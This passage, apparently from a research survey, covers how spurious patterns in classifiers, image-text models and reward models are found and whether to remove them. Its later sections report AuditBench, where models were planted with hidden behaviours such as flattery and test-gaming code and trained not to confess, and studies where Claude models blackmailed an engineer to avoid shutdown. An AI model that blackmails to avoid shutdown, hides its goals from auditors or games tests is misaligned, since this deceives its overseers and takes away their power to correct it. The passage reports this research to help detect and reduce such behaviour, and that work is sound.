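A pattern in the training data is a problem only if the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this reliance in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and writes each suspected pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains 'never'". The researchers keep the patterns that correlate with a label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

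On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, UNMASK found ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The only pattern that neither model relied on was one of the strongest. In it, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", which multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about ten. A developer who ranked patterns by correlation alone would have wasted effort removing it.

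On the CivilComments collection, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight identity groups in the dataset's labels, but it missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on groups built from these patterns still raised its worst-group accuracy to 71.8%, from 59.0% with ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled.

UNMASK can't find a pattern that no line of code can express, such as a subtle writing style. On one part of a dataset for testing reward models, none of its 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the data may contain no such patterns, or the code may be unable to describe them.

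Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for patterns in models that match images to text. One model writes a caption for every image in a collection, and another extracts the things each caption mentions. The model under test then ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person". For each thing *e*, SPELUNKA compares how often it appears in the top results and in the whole collection:

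$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

Captions that contain errors can still reveal a difference between the two sets. Suppose the captioner mentions a smile in 60% of photographs that have one and in 10% of those that don't. If smiles are 20 percentage points more common in the top results, the captions show a difference of (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 points. The difference is smaller but keeps its direction, provided that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in both sets. If the captioner never mentions a detail, the captions show no difference in it, however much the model relies on it.

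For the query "person", Asian women were 18.7 points more common among the top results of one model, AIMv2, than in the whole collection of faces. In a second collection, the difference was 16.8 points. Parent and colleagues could compare 15 associations across the two collections, and 14 had the same direction in both. They also used the associations to predict which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUROC of 0.93. This shows that the associations are closely tied to the ranking, but it doesn't show that they are mistakes. Parent and colleagues leave it to people to judge which ones are harmful.

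### How often auditors find a hidden behaviour

Without a full list of a real model's unintended patterns, researchers can't calculate what share of them a search has found. But they can plant a behaviour and count how often an auditor finds it. The 2025 audit of a hidden objective did this with one model and four teams of people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did it with 56 models and an automated auditor.

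The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter every user, while others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or praise only researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stricter method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to their summary of the work.

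The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's representations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
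| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The auditor also found different behaviours with different tools. With chat alone, it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it detected a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's reports, the counts were 37 and 41.

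The auditor didn't always follow up on the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The auditor saw sparse autoencoder features about the input and output formats of programming contests but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

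A more capable auditor would probably find more. But this one knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect than those that arise on their own.

### Known biases that persist

Finding a bias doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the rankings, and found that several well-known biases remained. They tried to correct most of these biases by erasing a direction from the model's representations, such as the average difference between its representations of hedged and direct answers.

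| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them | Shrank the bias in both directions |
| Hedging | All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Reduced the bias in all five |
| Position | All five favoured some answer positions over others | Clearly reduced the variation in three |
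| Agreeing with the user | Backed the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | Also reduced agreement with right answers, or had other costs |
| Writing style | Scores were weakly correlated with how much an answer resembled particular language models' writing | Fein and colleagues expect a simple correction to fail |

The length result shows that trying to remove an unintended correlation can overcorrect. Developers trained the newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and several of those models then preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

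The corrections that worked barely lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models, which was 70.1% before any correction, 70.1% after the one for hedging and 69.3% after all three. Agreement with the user was harder to remove because users are often right. The figures in the table come only from questions that the reward model could answer correctly without the user's suggestion, so it had no good reason to follow the suggestion.

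The same correction can help one model and harm another. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly reward models' preference for high over low stated confidence correlated with whether the answer was right. Subtracting the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where those directions had apparently been useful.

### When removal pays

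The decision to remove a pattern after finding it depends on whether using it wrongs anyone, how often it will fail in use, how bad a failure would be, the downsides of removing it, and what the model would rely on instead. If only accuracy matters, simple arithmetic can settle the decision.

Suppose that relying on a pattern adds *g* points of accuracy in cases where the pattern holds and loses *l* points in cases where it fails. If it fails in a share *q* of cases, the average gain from keeping it is

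$$(1 - q)\,g - q\,l$$

This is negative, so removal pays, when

$$q > \frac{g}{g + l}$$

If a pattern adds 2 points when it holds and loses 30 when it fails, keeping it breaks even at a failure rate of 2/32, or 6.25%. Keeping it gains 0.4 points on average if it fails in 5% of cases, and loses 1.2 if it fails in 10%.

In Khani and Liang's lipstick experiment, using earrings as a clue raised accuracy by about 5.1 points for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and lowered it by about 7.7 points for people who wore only one. With those effects, the clue raises average accuracy if fewer than about 40% of people wear only one, and lowers it if more do. In the photographs, 32.2% of people wore only one, so keeping the clue gained one point on average.

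Removal can also do damage. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the patterns that BERT relied on, accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell by about 15 points. If removal lowers accuracy by *c* points in every case, the break-even point becomes (*g* + *c*)/(*g* + *l*). If *c* is 1 point, it rises from 6.25% to 9.4%.

The calculation also assumes that removing the pattern saves the full 30 points in every case where the pattern would have failed. But a model that has lost one shortcut may rely more on another, as the networks trained on UrbanCars did. If the second shortcut fails in many of the same cases and removal saves only 10 points, the break-even point becomes 2/12, or 16.7%. A developer can measure the actual saving by retraining the model and testing it where both patterns fail.

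The failure rate is usually the hardest number to get. The training data can't supply it, because the pattern may hold there far more often than it will in use. If a hospital can say only that a clue will fail for between 2% and 15% of its patients, it can't use a break-even point of 6.25% to decide what to do. To narrow that range, it needs X-rays from the places where it will use the model.

### Unfair treatment and catastrophic failure

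Averaging accuracy over everyone lets gains for some people offset losses to others. A hiring model might become slightly more accurate for most applicants by marking down one group, and if that group were small enough, average accuracy would be higher with the pattern than without it. Accuracy is also measured against the recorded labels, which are assumed to be correct, so judging by it would favour keeping the bias against African American English that hate-speech classifiers learned from their annotators. Whether a pattern treats people unfairly is a moral and sometimes a legal question, and a developer has to settle it before comparing accuracy.

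When failures could be catastrophic, developers need to weigh benefit against harm instead of relying on accuracy, which counts every error equally. If a pattern brings 2 units of benefit when it holds and does 2 million units of harm when it fails, removing it is better if it fails more than about once in a million cases. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than that, a developer would need about three million realistic tests without a failure. The pattern might also fail only in situations that nobody can safely stage. And if one failure could be irreversible, a good average over many cases is not enough, since there may be no later cases to make up for it. Limiting what the model can do is then more sensible than relying on an estimated failure rate.

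### Alternatives to removal

A developer can leave a pattern in place and have the model decline to answer when it isn't sure. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and declining scores 0, the model should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. This works only if the model's confidence is reliable, and a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong. Training may also discourage caution. On average, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were 22.6% less accurate at picking the right answer when that answer began with an admission of doubt. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for sounding certain, though Fein and colleagues didn't test how much of the bias it would learn.

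Asking the user makes sense when the right default depends on what the user wants. An image generator could ask whether a picture of nurses should reflect a particular period, since neither always keeping nor always removing the link between nurses and women would suit every request. But a user can't tell whether a classifier has mistaken a watermark for a carton, and a pattern often harms someone other than the user, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter is screening. Asking can also introduce a new bias if the model tends to agree with whatever the user suggests.

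Monitoring means watching a model in use and stepping in when a pattern causes trouble. It suits failures that are visible and reversible. For language models, it often involves reading their outputs and written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects this to become less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Such tools may need to improve considerably, since in AuditBench they did worse than the best methods that used only the model's text.

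The most ambitious alternative is training that specifies the intended behaviour better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model could act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in earlier training about how an AI would behave, probably from science fiction. They didn't try to delete this unintended pattern.

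Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. A much smaller dataset did equally well, even though in its examples the user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The explanations mattered most here too. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

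Training on dilemmas like those in the test also made the test less useful as a warning, because it improved the score without reducing misalignment in separate audits. The advice dataset did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models that were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave adopted different values after identical fine-tuning.

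Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from gaming its rewards if other parts of its training encourage that, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. Lindsey is more cautious, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with that warning, Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the principles still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.
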